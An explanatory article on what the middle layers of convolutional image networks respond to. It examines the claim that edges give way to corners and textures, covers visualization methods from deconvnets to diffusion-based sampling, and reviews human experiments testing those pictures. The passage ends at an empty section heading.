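# Texture and Corner Features in the Middle Layers of Convolutional Networks

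## The claim that edges give way to textures

A convolutional neural network is an image-recognition program that passes a picture through layers of small filters and outputs a guess about what the picture shows. Training sets the filters, not a human designer, so researchers have to find out what a filter deep inside the network responds to, usually by making pictures of the patterns that activate it most. A standard description based on those pictures is that the first layers respond to edges, the middle layers to corners and textures, and the later layers to parts of objects and then to whole objects. Its two best-known sources are Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017).

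The description is fairly accurate about how the pictures look. But people also take it to mean that the middle layers consist mostly of texture detectors, or that networks recognise things by their texture, which are different claims.

### From image to feature map

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides its filters across the grids. Each filter, or *channel*, is a small block of learned weights. At every position the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. That last step is *rectification*. For a filter 3 pixels wide and 3 high, the whole operation is

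$$F_j(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_j+\sum_{c}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_{j,c,u,v}\,I_c(x+u,\,y+v)\Big)$$

where $I_c$ is the $c$-th input grid, $w$ holds the weights of channel $j$ and $b_j$ is its constant. The grid of results, $F_j$, is the channel's *feature map*. A channel at one particular position is a *unit*.

A filter whose three rows all read −1, 0, 1 gives a total of 3 over a patch of a grey image that is dark (0) except for a bright right-hand column (1). Over an evenly lit patch, the weights cancel and the total is 0. If the bright column is on the left instead, the total is −3, which rectification turns into 0. This channel therefore responds to vertical edges, but only those that go from dark on the left to bright on the right.

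The next layer takes the whole stack of feature maps as its input instead of the three colours. Some layers have a *pooling* step between them. The most common form keeps the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves the width and height of every map. At the end, fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the last maps into a score for each class.

Most of the founding studies used a few networks, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its competition set has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, won the 2012 competition with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, against 26.1 per cent for the runner-up. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-19, which has sixteen convolutional layers and uses only 3×3 filters.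 InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, won the 2014 classification contest with a more complicated design that runs filters of several sizes side by side. ResNet-50, from 2015, has fifty layers and uses "skip connections", which add the input of a block of layers to its output.

### How much of the image one unit covers

A unit's *receptive field* is the region of the input image that can affect its response. In the first convolutional layer of VGG-19, the field is the size of the filter, 3 pixels across. A unit in the second layer takes input from a 3×3 block of first-layer units, whose fields overlap, so its own field is 5 pixels across rather than 9. The first pooling step widens the field by only one pixel, but it also halves the resolution, so neighbouring outputs are 2 image pixels apart. After that, each 3-wide filter adds 4 pixels to the field's width instead of 2, and after the second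 pooling step each adds 8.

| Step in VGG-19 | Window width | Spacing of its inputs, in image pixels | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| conv1_2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| first pooling | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| conv2_1 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| conv2_2 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| second pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| conv3_1 | 3 | 4 | 24 |

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general rule for a network with a single path from input to output:

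$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the window width of layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the distance its window moves between outputs. For conv3_1 the sum is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 8 = 24. A square 24 pixels wide covers just over one per cent of the usual 224-pixel image.

Three pixels are enough for an edge, which needs only a darker side and a lighter side. Simonyan and Zisserman chose 3×3 as the smallest filter that can tell left from right and up from down and still have a centre. A mesh needs more room, because repetition is what makes it a mesh. Suppose the wires of a fence lie 8 pixels apart. A 3-pixel window on the fence contains a bit of one wire, or a crossing, or a blank gap, and any of those could just as well come from a window frame or a bare wall. A 24-pixel window contains three wires in each direction wherever it falls.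 (A mesh with one-pixel wires and one-pixel gaps would squeeze into 3 pixels, but few photographs contain one.)

The figure of 24 is an upper limit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence within a receptive field follows a Gaussian curve, strongest at the centre, so only a fraction of the field has much effect. Receptive field size can rule out patterns for units with small fields, but not for units with large ones. By Araujo and colleagues' count, units at the end of ResNet-50 have a receptive field of 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, so as far as size is concerned, they could all respond to mesh. Receptive field arithmetic therefore explains why coarse textures cannot come first, but only the study of trained networks can establish that objects, rather than ever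 larger textures, come last.

Layer numbers also aren't directly comparable between networks. In the version of AlexNet tabulated in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), the second convolution has a receptive field 47 pixels wide. In VGG-19, the second convolution's is 5 pixels wide, and it takes eight convolutions to reach 48. "Layer 2" in a study of an AlexNet-like network is therefore closer in receptive field size to a much deeper layer of VGG-19.

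### Where the parts lie

An *edge* is a boundary where brightness or colour changes, running in one direction. A *curve* is an edge whose direction changes steadily along its length. A *corner* is where two edges of different orientation meet. All three depend on position. For example, an L, a T and a plus sign can each consist of one vertical and one horizontal stroke of the same length, and differ only in where the strokes are placed. A unit that responds to top-left corners therefore has to combine a horizontal edge in one part of its receptive field with a vertical edge in another, rather than just count edges.

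A *texture* is a pattern defined by statistics that stay the same across a region, whatever the exact position of its elements. Slide a mesh three pixels sideways and it is still the same mesh. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned this into a formula. For each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in layer $l$, they multiplied the two feature maps together position by position and summed over all positions $k$:

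$$G^l_{ij}=\sum_k F^l_{ik}F^l_{jk}$$

The resulting table, the Gram matrix, records which channels tend to be active together, but not where. Shuffling the positions in every feature map in the same way therefore leaves the matrix unchanged. Researchers still use it as a working description of texture. For example, *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) applies it to a range of newer networks.

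Gatys and colleagues then started from random noise and adjusted it until its Gram matrices in VGG-19 matched those of a real texture. The result was close to noise when they matched only the first layer, but almost indistinguishable from the original when they matched all layers up to the fourth pooling step. Each added layer let the method capture larger structures, as expected from the receptive-field arithmetic.

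One layer can contain both position-dependent and position-independent responses, a difference that a single label such as "the texture layer" obscures. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) reports a unit in conv3_1 of VGG-19 that responds to a dark grid wherever the grid lines fall, and another in the same layer that responds to a circular shape only in the lower half of its receptive field.

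### The claim as published

Zeiler and Fergus took a random subset of the channels in layers 2 to 5 of a modified AlexNet and, for each channel, reconstructed the image structures that produced its nine strongest responses to the ImageNet validation photographs. They reported that layer 2 responds to corners and other conjunctions of edges and colours. Layer 3 captures similar textures, such as mesh patterns and text. Layer 4 is more specific to particular classes, with channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 shows entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in a variety of poses.

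Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert synthesised pictures for InceptionV1. The Google Research blog post announcing their article, *Feature Visualization* (2017), says that the network starts by detecting edges, then uses edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts of objects. Five grids of pictures are labelled Edges, Textures, Patterns, Parts and Objects. The article's appendix goes through the later layers one by one. It describes "quite interesting textures" in mixed3a and more complex but still very local ones in mixed3b. Parts of objects begin to appear in the next layer, which follows a pooling step. Several layers later, among channels for particular animals, Olah and his colleagues still found texture detectors, for things like ice cream, bread and cauliflower.

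The two accounts agree less neatly than later summaries suggest. The 2013 account places corners one layer before textures, while the 2017 account has no separate label for corners. The phrase "corners and textures in the middle" combines the two. In *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues returned to InceptionV1 and sorted its early channels by hand. They found corner detectors, tiny curve detectors and several sorts of texture detector together in conv2d2, the third convolutional layer, where about a quarter of the channels detect plain lines. They called the layers up to and including mixed3b "early vision". The word "middle" is also loose, since the first textures in InceptionV1 appear well before the halfway point and conv3_1 is only the fifth of VGG-19's sixteen convolutional layers.

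Even so, the description has continued to spread. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* changes it slightly, placing "edges and simple textures" together in the first layers. That fits *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), in which the early layers of MobileNet, a more compact network, show edges and fine textures at the same depth. A physics paper, *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026), gives the traditional order and sensibly warns that a single filter rarely corresponds to one concept a person would recognise. In *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026), a study of a small network trained on eye scans, the summary assigns edges to layers 1–2 and textures to layers 3–4, although the fuller description credits the shallow layers with "edge- and texture-like" responses. That study displayed sixteen channels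 per layer and judged them by eye, which makes the familiar sequence easy to find if one already expects it.

### Three readings

The most modest version of the claim is that pictures from shallow layers look like edges and pictures from somewhat deeper layers look like textures. Testing this requires pictures made in the same way at every depth, from channels that were not chosen for their appearance. The method matters because most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* drive a channel at every position at once, which repeats a small pattern across the frame, and almost anything repeated this way looks like a texture. Cadena and colleagues describe a unit in VGG-19 that responds to a circular pattern in one corner of its receptive field, with rays pointing away from it. Optimising for all positions together produced a field of oriented edges without the circle.

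A stronger version of the claim is that texture detectors make up a larger share of the middle layers than of the layers before or after. Galleries of pictures are not enough to show this. Conv3_1 in VGG-19 has 256 channels, and if one in five responded to textures, those 51 channels would fill a page with convincing pictures but still be a small minority of the layer. Testing the claim requires applying one rule for what counts as a texture detector to every channel in every layer, then counting the detectors. The result may well depend on the rule. The first layer where textures appear also need not be the layer where they are most common, and published descriptions are seldom clear about which one they refer to.

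The last reading concerns decisions, such as whether the network calls a cat a cat because of its fur or its outline. Pictures of the channels and counts of detectors can't settle this, since later layers can give a large group of channels almost no weight, or a small group a great deal. The evidence has to come from changing the image and measuring the effect on the output. In an early experiment of this kind, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded, for each position, the probability of the correct class and the activity of the strongest feature map in layer 5. For one photograph of a car, that feature map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but covering a wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most. Even an accurate picture of the most active channel would not have shown which part of the car mattered most to the classification. A grey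 square hides an object's surface and outline together, so separating their effects requires images in which the texture belongs to one class and the shape to another.

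## Making pictures of what a middle-layer unit responds to

A first-layer filter can be displayed as an image because its weights correspond to the red, green and blue values of pixels. Filters from the second layer on cannot be displayed this way because their input channels are not colours. A filter in conv3_1 of VGG-19, for example, has weights for 128 such channels. Researchers therefore trace a unit's response to a photograph back to the pixels, synthesise an image that produces a strong response, or collect photographs that do. All of these methods add artefacts to the pictures, some of which look like texture.

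### Tracing one response back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus ran a photograph through the network, chose one activation in the layer they were studying and set every other activation in that layer to zero. Then they ran the network's operations in reverse, using what they called a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It needs no training because it reuses the original network's filters.

To get from one layer to the layer beneath, the deconvnet first undoes the pooling. Pooling discards the location of each block's largest value, so Zeiler and Fergus recorded these locations during the forward pass as "switches". If the largest value in a block came from the bottom right, the deconvnet puts it back there and sets the rest of the block to zero. Next it rectifies the result, setting negative values to zero, because the original feature maps contain none. Finally it applies the transposed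 filters. For each remaining value, it multiplies the channel's filter by that value and adds the result to the layer below at the corresponding position, summing where copies overlap. In code, this is an ordinary convolution with each filter flipped vertically and horizontally. The deconvnet repeats these three steps until it reaches the pixels.

The vertical-edge filter whose rows are −1, 0, 1 gave a response of 3 over a patch with rows of 0, 0, 1. Stamping the filter back with a value of 3 produces rows of −3, 0, 3. The edge is in the right place and has its bright side on the right, but the left column is darker than the middle one, although the two were equally dark in the photograph. This is because the result is the filter scaled by the response. In deeper layers the photograph has more influence, but only through the switches. Without any pooling, every photograph would yield the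 same picture for a given channel, apart from its contrast.

Zeiler and Fergus printed the original image patches next to the nine reconstructions for each channel. For one channel in layer 5, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions all showed the grass behind the objects. The pictures also revealed a flaw in AlexNet. Its first layer moves its filters 4 pixels at a time, and this large stride created false patterns, known as aliasing, in the second-layer pictures. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the stride to 2 and the filter width from 11 pixels to 7, and the false patterns disappeared.

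### Climbing the gradient

Activation maximisation needs no photograph. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed it as a search for the image $x$ that most activates unit $i$ of layer $j$:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho}\; h_{ij}(\theta,x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trained weights, which stay fixed, and $\lVert x\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Fixing this norm at $\rho$ prevents the activation from being increased indefinitely just by raising the contrast. For a first-layer unit, whose activation is a weighted sum of pixels, the best image is proportional to the weights. For the edge filter, that image has rows proportional to −1, 0, 1, the same pattern the deconvnet produces.

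For deeper units no such formula exists, so the search proceeds in small steps. It starts from random noise, computes how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and moves every pixel in the direction that helps:

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation and $\eta$ the step size. The calculation is the one used to train networks, except that the image changes and the weights do not. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to keep its norm fixed. They also maximised the unit's total before its non-linear output function. That precaution matters with rectified units, because a unit stuck at zero has a gradient of zero and gives the search no direction.

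Their networks were not convolutional, and their natural images were patches only 12 pixels square. From nine random starting points, most runs for a given unit ended at roughly the same pattern, and for some second- and third-layer units in one of the networks, the runs produced corners. On patches 20 pixels square, the runs ended at different patterns. A full-size image has far more pixels to vary, so there is little reason to expect a single best picture for a unit deep in a modern network.

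A worse problem with full-size images is that the result looks like static, because nothing in the objective requires it to resemble a photograph. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, and changing each one imperceptibly in the right direction can together produce a very large activation. *Adversarial examples*, photographs with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them, exploit the same weakness.

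It is less clear why the static is so fine-grained. *Feature Visualization* attributes much of it to pooling and to filters that move more than one position at a time, both of which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. A 2×2 max-pooling step, for example, passes the whole gradient to one of its four inputs and nothing to the others. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) hypothesize another cause. In the first layers of their networks, the five edge filters for the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. To use both, the second layer would need larger weights on the fine filters, and those weights would amplify fine detail when the gradient passes back down. Both explanations could be correct.

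### Constraints, and the looks they impose

Researchers restrict the search so that the pictures are readable. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) lists five restrictions from papers published between 2013 and 2015, including blurring, jitter and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.

Yosinski and colleagues applied a clean-up operation $r$ after every gradient step:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

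Yosinski and colleagues tried four operations: shrinking all the pixel values slightly, blurring, zeroing the faintest pixels, and zeroing the pixels that contribute least to the activation. After testing 300 random combinations of settings, they kept four combinations. For the same output unit, "gorilla", one combination gives broad, smooth shapes, another gives fine detail, and another gives a few patches of detail on an empty background. For their gallery of features at every layer, they chose the combination that gives broad shapes, which blurs the image every fourth step, so the gallery is poorly suited to showing channels that respond to a fine mesh.

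Blurring weakens edges along with noise, because both consist of fine detail. A total variation penalty, which discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, has the same drawback. A bilateral filter works somewhat better because it smooths an image but preserves its strong edges.

Random transformations suppress the noise more selectively. Before each step, the program shifts, rescales and rotates the image slightly, so only patterns that still activate the unit after small movements can build up. Static cannot build up, because a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next turns into its own negative when it moves by a pixel. For *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps, and at each one they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. For units with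 small receptive fields, shifts of that size also favour patterns that fill the canvas.

The 2017 pictures also owe their look to a change of coordinates. Instead of adjusting pixels, the program adjusts the strengths of waves that add up to the image:

$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z)$$

Here $z$ holds one adjustable number per wave, $w$ gives broad waves a larger scale than fine ones, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, the inverse Fourier transform, adds the waves together. Broad waves carry most of the energy in photographs, and the scaling matches this by letting them change more easily. The program also replaces red, green and blue with combinations that vary independently in the training photographs. Fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently favours it, so the scaling suppresses detail less than blurring does. But each number now controls a wave that crosses the entire canvas, and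 a few strong waves make regular ripples.

The tightest constraint is a natural-image prior, a model of what photographs look like. One common method is to train a second network, the generator, to produce photographs and search only among its outputs. Another is to penalise any patch that differs too much from its nearest match in a database of real patches. These methods produce the most realistic pictures, but if a dog's eye appears above a patch of fur, it is hard to tell whether the classifier responded to the eye or the generator added it.

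### One unit or a whole channel

Gradient ascent needs a single number to raise. It can be the activation of one unit, $F_j(x_0,y_0)$, or the total of the channel over all positions:

$$S_j=\sum_{x,y}F_j(x,y)$$

Olah and his colleagues used the whole channel for most of their images. In *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, which displays every channel from mixed3a onwards, they warn that a unit in mixed3a has a small receptive field, so the pictures show a tiling of such fields. They don't suggest looking at single units until mixed4c, four layers later.

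A toy corner detector shows how much difference the choice can make. Suppose a channel responds to the top-left corners of bright shapes on a dark background. Let $h$ be 1 wherever brightness rises going down the image, and $v$ be 1 wherever it rises going right, with both 0 elsewhere. The channel combines them with an offset:

$$F(x,y)=\max\big(0,\;h(x+2,y)+v(x,y+2)-1\big)$$

The response is 1 if there is a horizontal edge just to the right of the point and a vertical edge just below it, and 0 if there is only one.

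Maximising one unit produces one corner, because two short edges bring the activation to its maximum of 1 and nothing elsewhere on the canvas affects it. Maximising the whole channel fills the canvas with corners, because each one adds 1 to the total. Brightness rises at every corner, so it has to fall again before the next corner can begin. Each corner becomes part of a small bright square if the brightness falls abruptly, or part of a shape more like a fish scale if it falls gradually. With squares 4 pixels wide and gaps of 4 pixels, a 224-pixel canvas holds 28 × 28 = 784 corners, which gives a total activation of 784.

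The channel responds to two edges in a fixed arrangement that forms one corner of each square, and it does not respond at all to the other three corners. Most people would still call the resulting picture checked cloth, and it fits the definition of a texture. A true mesh detector could produce a very similar picture.

Switching to a single unit solves this only if the random shifts are small enough. The two shifts used in 2017 can together move the image by up to 24 pixels, the full width of a conv3_1 receptive field in VGG-19. A single corner would often fall outside the unit's receptive field, so the image with the highest average activation would again have corners everywhere.

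Tiling may be part of the reason why the two founding accounts differ over corners. A deconvnet picture starts from one activation at one position, so a corner comes out as a corner. Yosinski and colleagues, who maximised individual units in a near-copy of AlexNet, also list corners among the patterns they recognised. The 2017 pictures, mostly of whole channels, have no heading for corners. (Conv2d2, the layer with the corner detectors, comes just before the appendix begins, which may matter as much as the tiling.)

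The same doubt applies to newer pictures. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* reports honeycombs, grids, checkerboards and spirals in the middle layers of MobileNet, and it too maximises whole channels, using random transformations and adjustable waves. Some of those channels may well detect honeycombs, but others may detect a single angle that the procedure then repeats.

The mesh that Zeiler and Fergus found in layer 3 is better evidence on this point because it came from single activations on real photographs, where nothing forces a pattern to repeat. A corner detector may also respond strongly to a photograph of a fence, but its reconstruction should show one crossing of the wires rather than the whole mesh.

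### Photographs, and the dog's head that was mostly fur

Dataset examples are crops from real photographs, not synthesized images. A researcher runs a large set of photographs through the network and records the channel's highest activation in each one and where it occurred. The researcher then sorts the photographs by activation and cuts out the receptive field at each recorded position. Researchers usually take the shortcut of showing only the top few crops, but a better sample also includes some from the middle of the range and some from near zero.

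A channel's top photographs can miss some of what it responds to. For one channel in the last convolutional layer of Yosinski and colleagues' network, all nine top photographs were of dogs' faces. But when the researchers fed the network live webcam video, the channel also responded to the flowers on a blanket. Neither the nine photographs nor the deconvnet reconstructions made from them contained flowers, but the synthetic images for the channel did contain hints of them.

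Keeping every photograph above a chosen cut-off creates a different bias. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that when strong activations are rare, most of the photographs kept are just above the cut-off, so moving it slightly can change the apparent meaning of a feature. Sampling from fixed bands of activation makes the result depend less on any one cut-off.

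Photographs also contain things the unit doesn't respond to, and *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out that it is often unclear which part of an image is responsible for the activation. Synthetic images help because the gradient that produces them doesn't add things that merely accompany the cause. The two kinds of picture are most useful for checking each other.

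Unit 143 of mixed4a in InceptionV1 is a good illustration. The ordinary synthetic image in *Feature Visualization* shows two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the channel detects the top of a dog's head. Olah and his colleagues then synthesised several images at once and added a term that rewards them for being different:

$$C=-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

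$G_a$ is the Gram matrix of image $a$, a table of which channels are active together, and "vec" writes it out as a single list. The fraction is 1 when two lists are proportional and gets smaller as they diverge. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

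The result is more persuasive because the extra term used Gram matrices, which describe texture. The fur persisted even though the term was pushing the images towards different textures. An acknowledged weakness of the method is that the pressure to differ can introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* had earlier sought variety by starting the search from different kinds of photograph, and Cadena and colleagues later developed a diversity method for measuring which changes to an image don't affect a unit's response.

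Anyone relying on the first picture would have counted a channel that responds mostly to fur as a head detector. This kind of mistake matters for the standard sequence because mixed4a is the layer where parts of objects begin to appear. A single synthetic image can make a texture detector look like a shape detector, and tiling can cause the opposite mistake.

### Newer methods

The 2017 recipe works less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make pictures for the output units of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches and does not rely on convolution. On average, the pictures contained far more fine detail than photographs do. The researchers saw no such excess with the older networks VGG and LeNet.

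Their alternative, MACO, fixes how strong each wave is and adjusts only its *phase*, meaning where its peaks and troughs fall:

$$x^*=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi^*}\big)$$

The strengths $r$ are averages over ImageNet photographs, and the search changes only the phases $\varphi$. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so fixing the strengths does little harm when the picture is of an object.

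MACO's fixed spectrum may be a bigger drawback when the picture is of a texture. A wire mesh that fills the canvas concentrates its energy in the few waves that match the spacing of its wires. The average over many photographs has no such peaks, so MACO cannot draw a clean mesh from edge to edge. Fel and colleagues note that an informative picture may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images. Their numerical comparisons cover only output units, and for internal layers they show only pictures, from blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of a transformer called FlexiViT. The one comparison on InceptionV1 comes from *Feature Accentuation* (2024), whose method starts from a real photograph and exaggerates whatever activates a chosen feature. MACO gave slightly noisier pictures with lower contrast in that comparison, so the researchers went back to the 2017 coordinates.

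In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) replace maximisation with matching the activations that real images produce. For an internal channel, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph, and run them through the network. They sort each earlier channel's activations from smallest to largest, average the sorted lists over the 50 patches, and adjust a synthetic image until its sorted lists match the averages. To keep out irrelevant background, they weight every activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the channel under study.

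They tested VITAL on 90 internal neurons of ResNet50, comparing synthetic images with the 50 real images that activate each neuron most. A synthetic image produced a stronger response than one of these real images 56 per cent of the time for VITAL, 31 per cent for the 2017 method and 26 per cent for MACO. Images from the 2017 method and MACO therefore usually activated a neuron less than the real images did, even though they were made to maximise its activation. The constraints on the images are a likely reason. In an experiment on FlexiViT's output units, Fel and colleagues found that removing MACO's random crops, added noise and the mask that hides unimportant areas raised the average activation from 5.12 to 11.7 but made the pictures less natural.

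VITAL also has a bias that matters for textures. Sorting discards position, just as a Gram matrix does, so the method copies how much of each feature a patch contains but not where it is. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in some pictures and difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. When they matched only the early layers of ResNet50, the pictures contained mostly colour and texture, and shape emerged as they matched deeper layers, which fits the standard sequence. The 90-neuron scores are less informative about this sequence because they average middle and late layers together, and the internal channels in the paper's worked examples come from the last hidden layer.

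The approach that Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026 replaces the single best image with a range of likely ones. They start from a *diffusion model*, a generator that turns noise into a realistic image over many small steps, and tilt its output towards images that activate the chosen feature:

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the image under the diffusion model, $s(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. With $\beta=1$, an image is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to appear as one with the same $p(x)$ whose activation is 2 units lower. In practice, the program also moves the image along the gradient of $s$ at every step of the generation. This method avoids a problem with maximisation, where the most extreme image can be quite unlike the images that ordinarily activate the feature.

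They also visualised features from a variant of a *sparse autoencoder* instead of single channels. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The features came from inside a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent vision model that learns from unlabelled images, so this is one of the few numerical comparisons on an internal layer. Across 100 features with high activations, the diffusion method and MACO reached similar average activations (16.2 and 16.5). Human raters scored how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept, giving the diffusion method 2.92 out of 4 and MACO 1.92.

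A picture can show a clear concept and still misrepresent what the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model of natural images may be biased towards plausible scenes and miss unnatural patterns that also activate a feature. Texture features are especially prone to this error. Fur in photographs usually appears on an animal, for example, so the picture may show a whole animal even if the unit responds only to fur.

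## Checking the pictures against responses to natural images

If a picture of a channel is accurate, someone who has studied it should be able to predict how the channel will respond to a new photograph. Researchers have been testing how well people make these predictions since 2020. Most of these experiments come from overlapping teams in Tübingen, so they share a design and its weaknesses.

### Choosing between two photographs

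Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on layers inside a network. Each trial showed two photographs, one that activates a particular channel of InceptionV1 strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant had to pick the strong one, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The participant usually also saw nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These were synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe in some blocks of trials and photographs in others, while the remaining blocks had no references.

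The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and 45 channels, five from each of the nine Inception blocks (mixed3a to mixed5b). The second had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and 80 channels from five of the blocks. It also varied the number of references.

| References shown | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
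| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strong only, second experiment | 73% | 65% |

Without reference images, people scored close to chance, so the synthetic images do help. Photographs help more, and people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them on correct trials. Experts did no better than laypeople. People did not score significantly higher on channels the researchers had picked for their clear pictures than on channels drawn at random, which is some reassurance that published galleries are representative.

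The score for photographs barely changed between the two experiments, but the score for synthetic images fell by ten points. The participants and most of the channels were different, so we can't tell which caused the drop. Either way, 82 per cent looks more like the top of a range than a fixed property of the method.

Borowski and colleagues defend using photographs as test images, although this may give photographs an unfair advantage as references, because the pictures are supposed to explain how a network treats natural images. The synthetic images also activated their channels roughly ten times as strongly as the top photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early, at the level the photographs reach, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. The crisp patterns in the galleries therefore correspond to activations far above those that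 ordinary photographs produce.

### What the scores say about lower and middle layers

The nine blocks include mixed3a and mixed3b, where Olah and his colleagues saw textures, and the later blocks where they saw parts of objects. Accuracy was fairly high throughout, though the lowest block, mixed3a, and the highest, mixed5b, seemed slightly harder than the rest with both kinds of reference. Synthetic images did not work best in the lower layers, contrary to what Borowski and colleagues had expected. But with ten people answering once about each of five channels, there were only 50 answers per block for each kind of reference. At 80 per cent accuracy, the margin of error on 50 answers is about 11 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between layers.

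One channel in mixed3a distinguishes horizontal from vertical stripes. This was clear in the photographs, but the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. The researchers suspect that this was caused by the term that forces the images to differ, along with settings that nobody had tuned for that layer. Even so, eight of the ten participants answered correctly with photographs and seven with synthetic images. The gap was much wider for a channel in mixed4d, with nine correct answers for photographs and four for synthetic images. For a channel in mixed5b, participants did better with synthetic images, giving nine correct answers compared with four for photographs.

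The experiments start at mixed3a, so they leave out conv2d2, the layer with InceptionV1's corner detectors and some of its first texture detectors. Including it might not have helped much, because the researchers ranked photographs by each channel's average activation over all positions in the image. The top photographs for a corner detector are then the ones with the most corners, such as photographs of fences and checked cloth. A participant who thought the channel detected mesh would be wrong, but would still pick the right photograph nearly every time. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that people have found something that correlates with the activation, but weak evidence about whether the channel detects textures or corners.

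The researchers also recorded activations before rectification, so the "weak" photographs are mostly those that push a channel furthest below zero. People can use these photographs to rule out the wrong answer, and three participants said they had relied on them. The next layer of the network doesn't receive that information, because rectification turns both slightly negative and very negative responses into zero.

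### Covering part of a photograph

Defenders of synthetic images argue that they isolate the cause of an activation better than photographs do. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. They took photographs that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. In one copy, they placed a 90-pixel-wide square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

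Crowdworkers were right 67 per cent of the time with synthetic references, 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and 60 per cent with no references. The two researchers, who knew how the task worked, did only 1 to 6 points better. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives 63 per cent, without any knowledge of the channel. The synthetic pictures therefore added about seven points to the score people got without references, and had no advantage over ordinary photographs in the one respect where they were supposed to be better.

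The task is a poor fit for texture channels, though. The square covers 16 per cent of a 224-pixel image. If gravel or fur fills the photograph evenly, covering one part lowers the average activation about as much as covering another, so the two copies activate the channel almost equally. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the copies. A low score on a texture channel may therefore only mean that the question had no clear answer.

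### Less extreme photographs and newer networks

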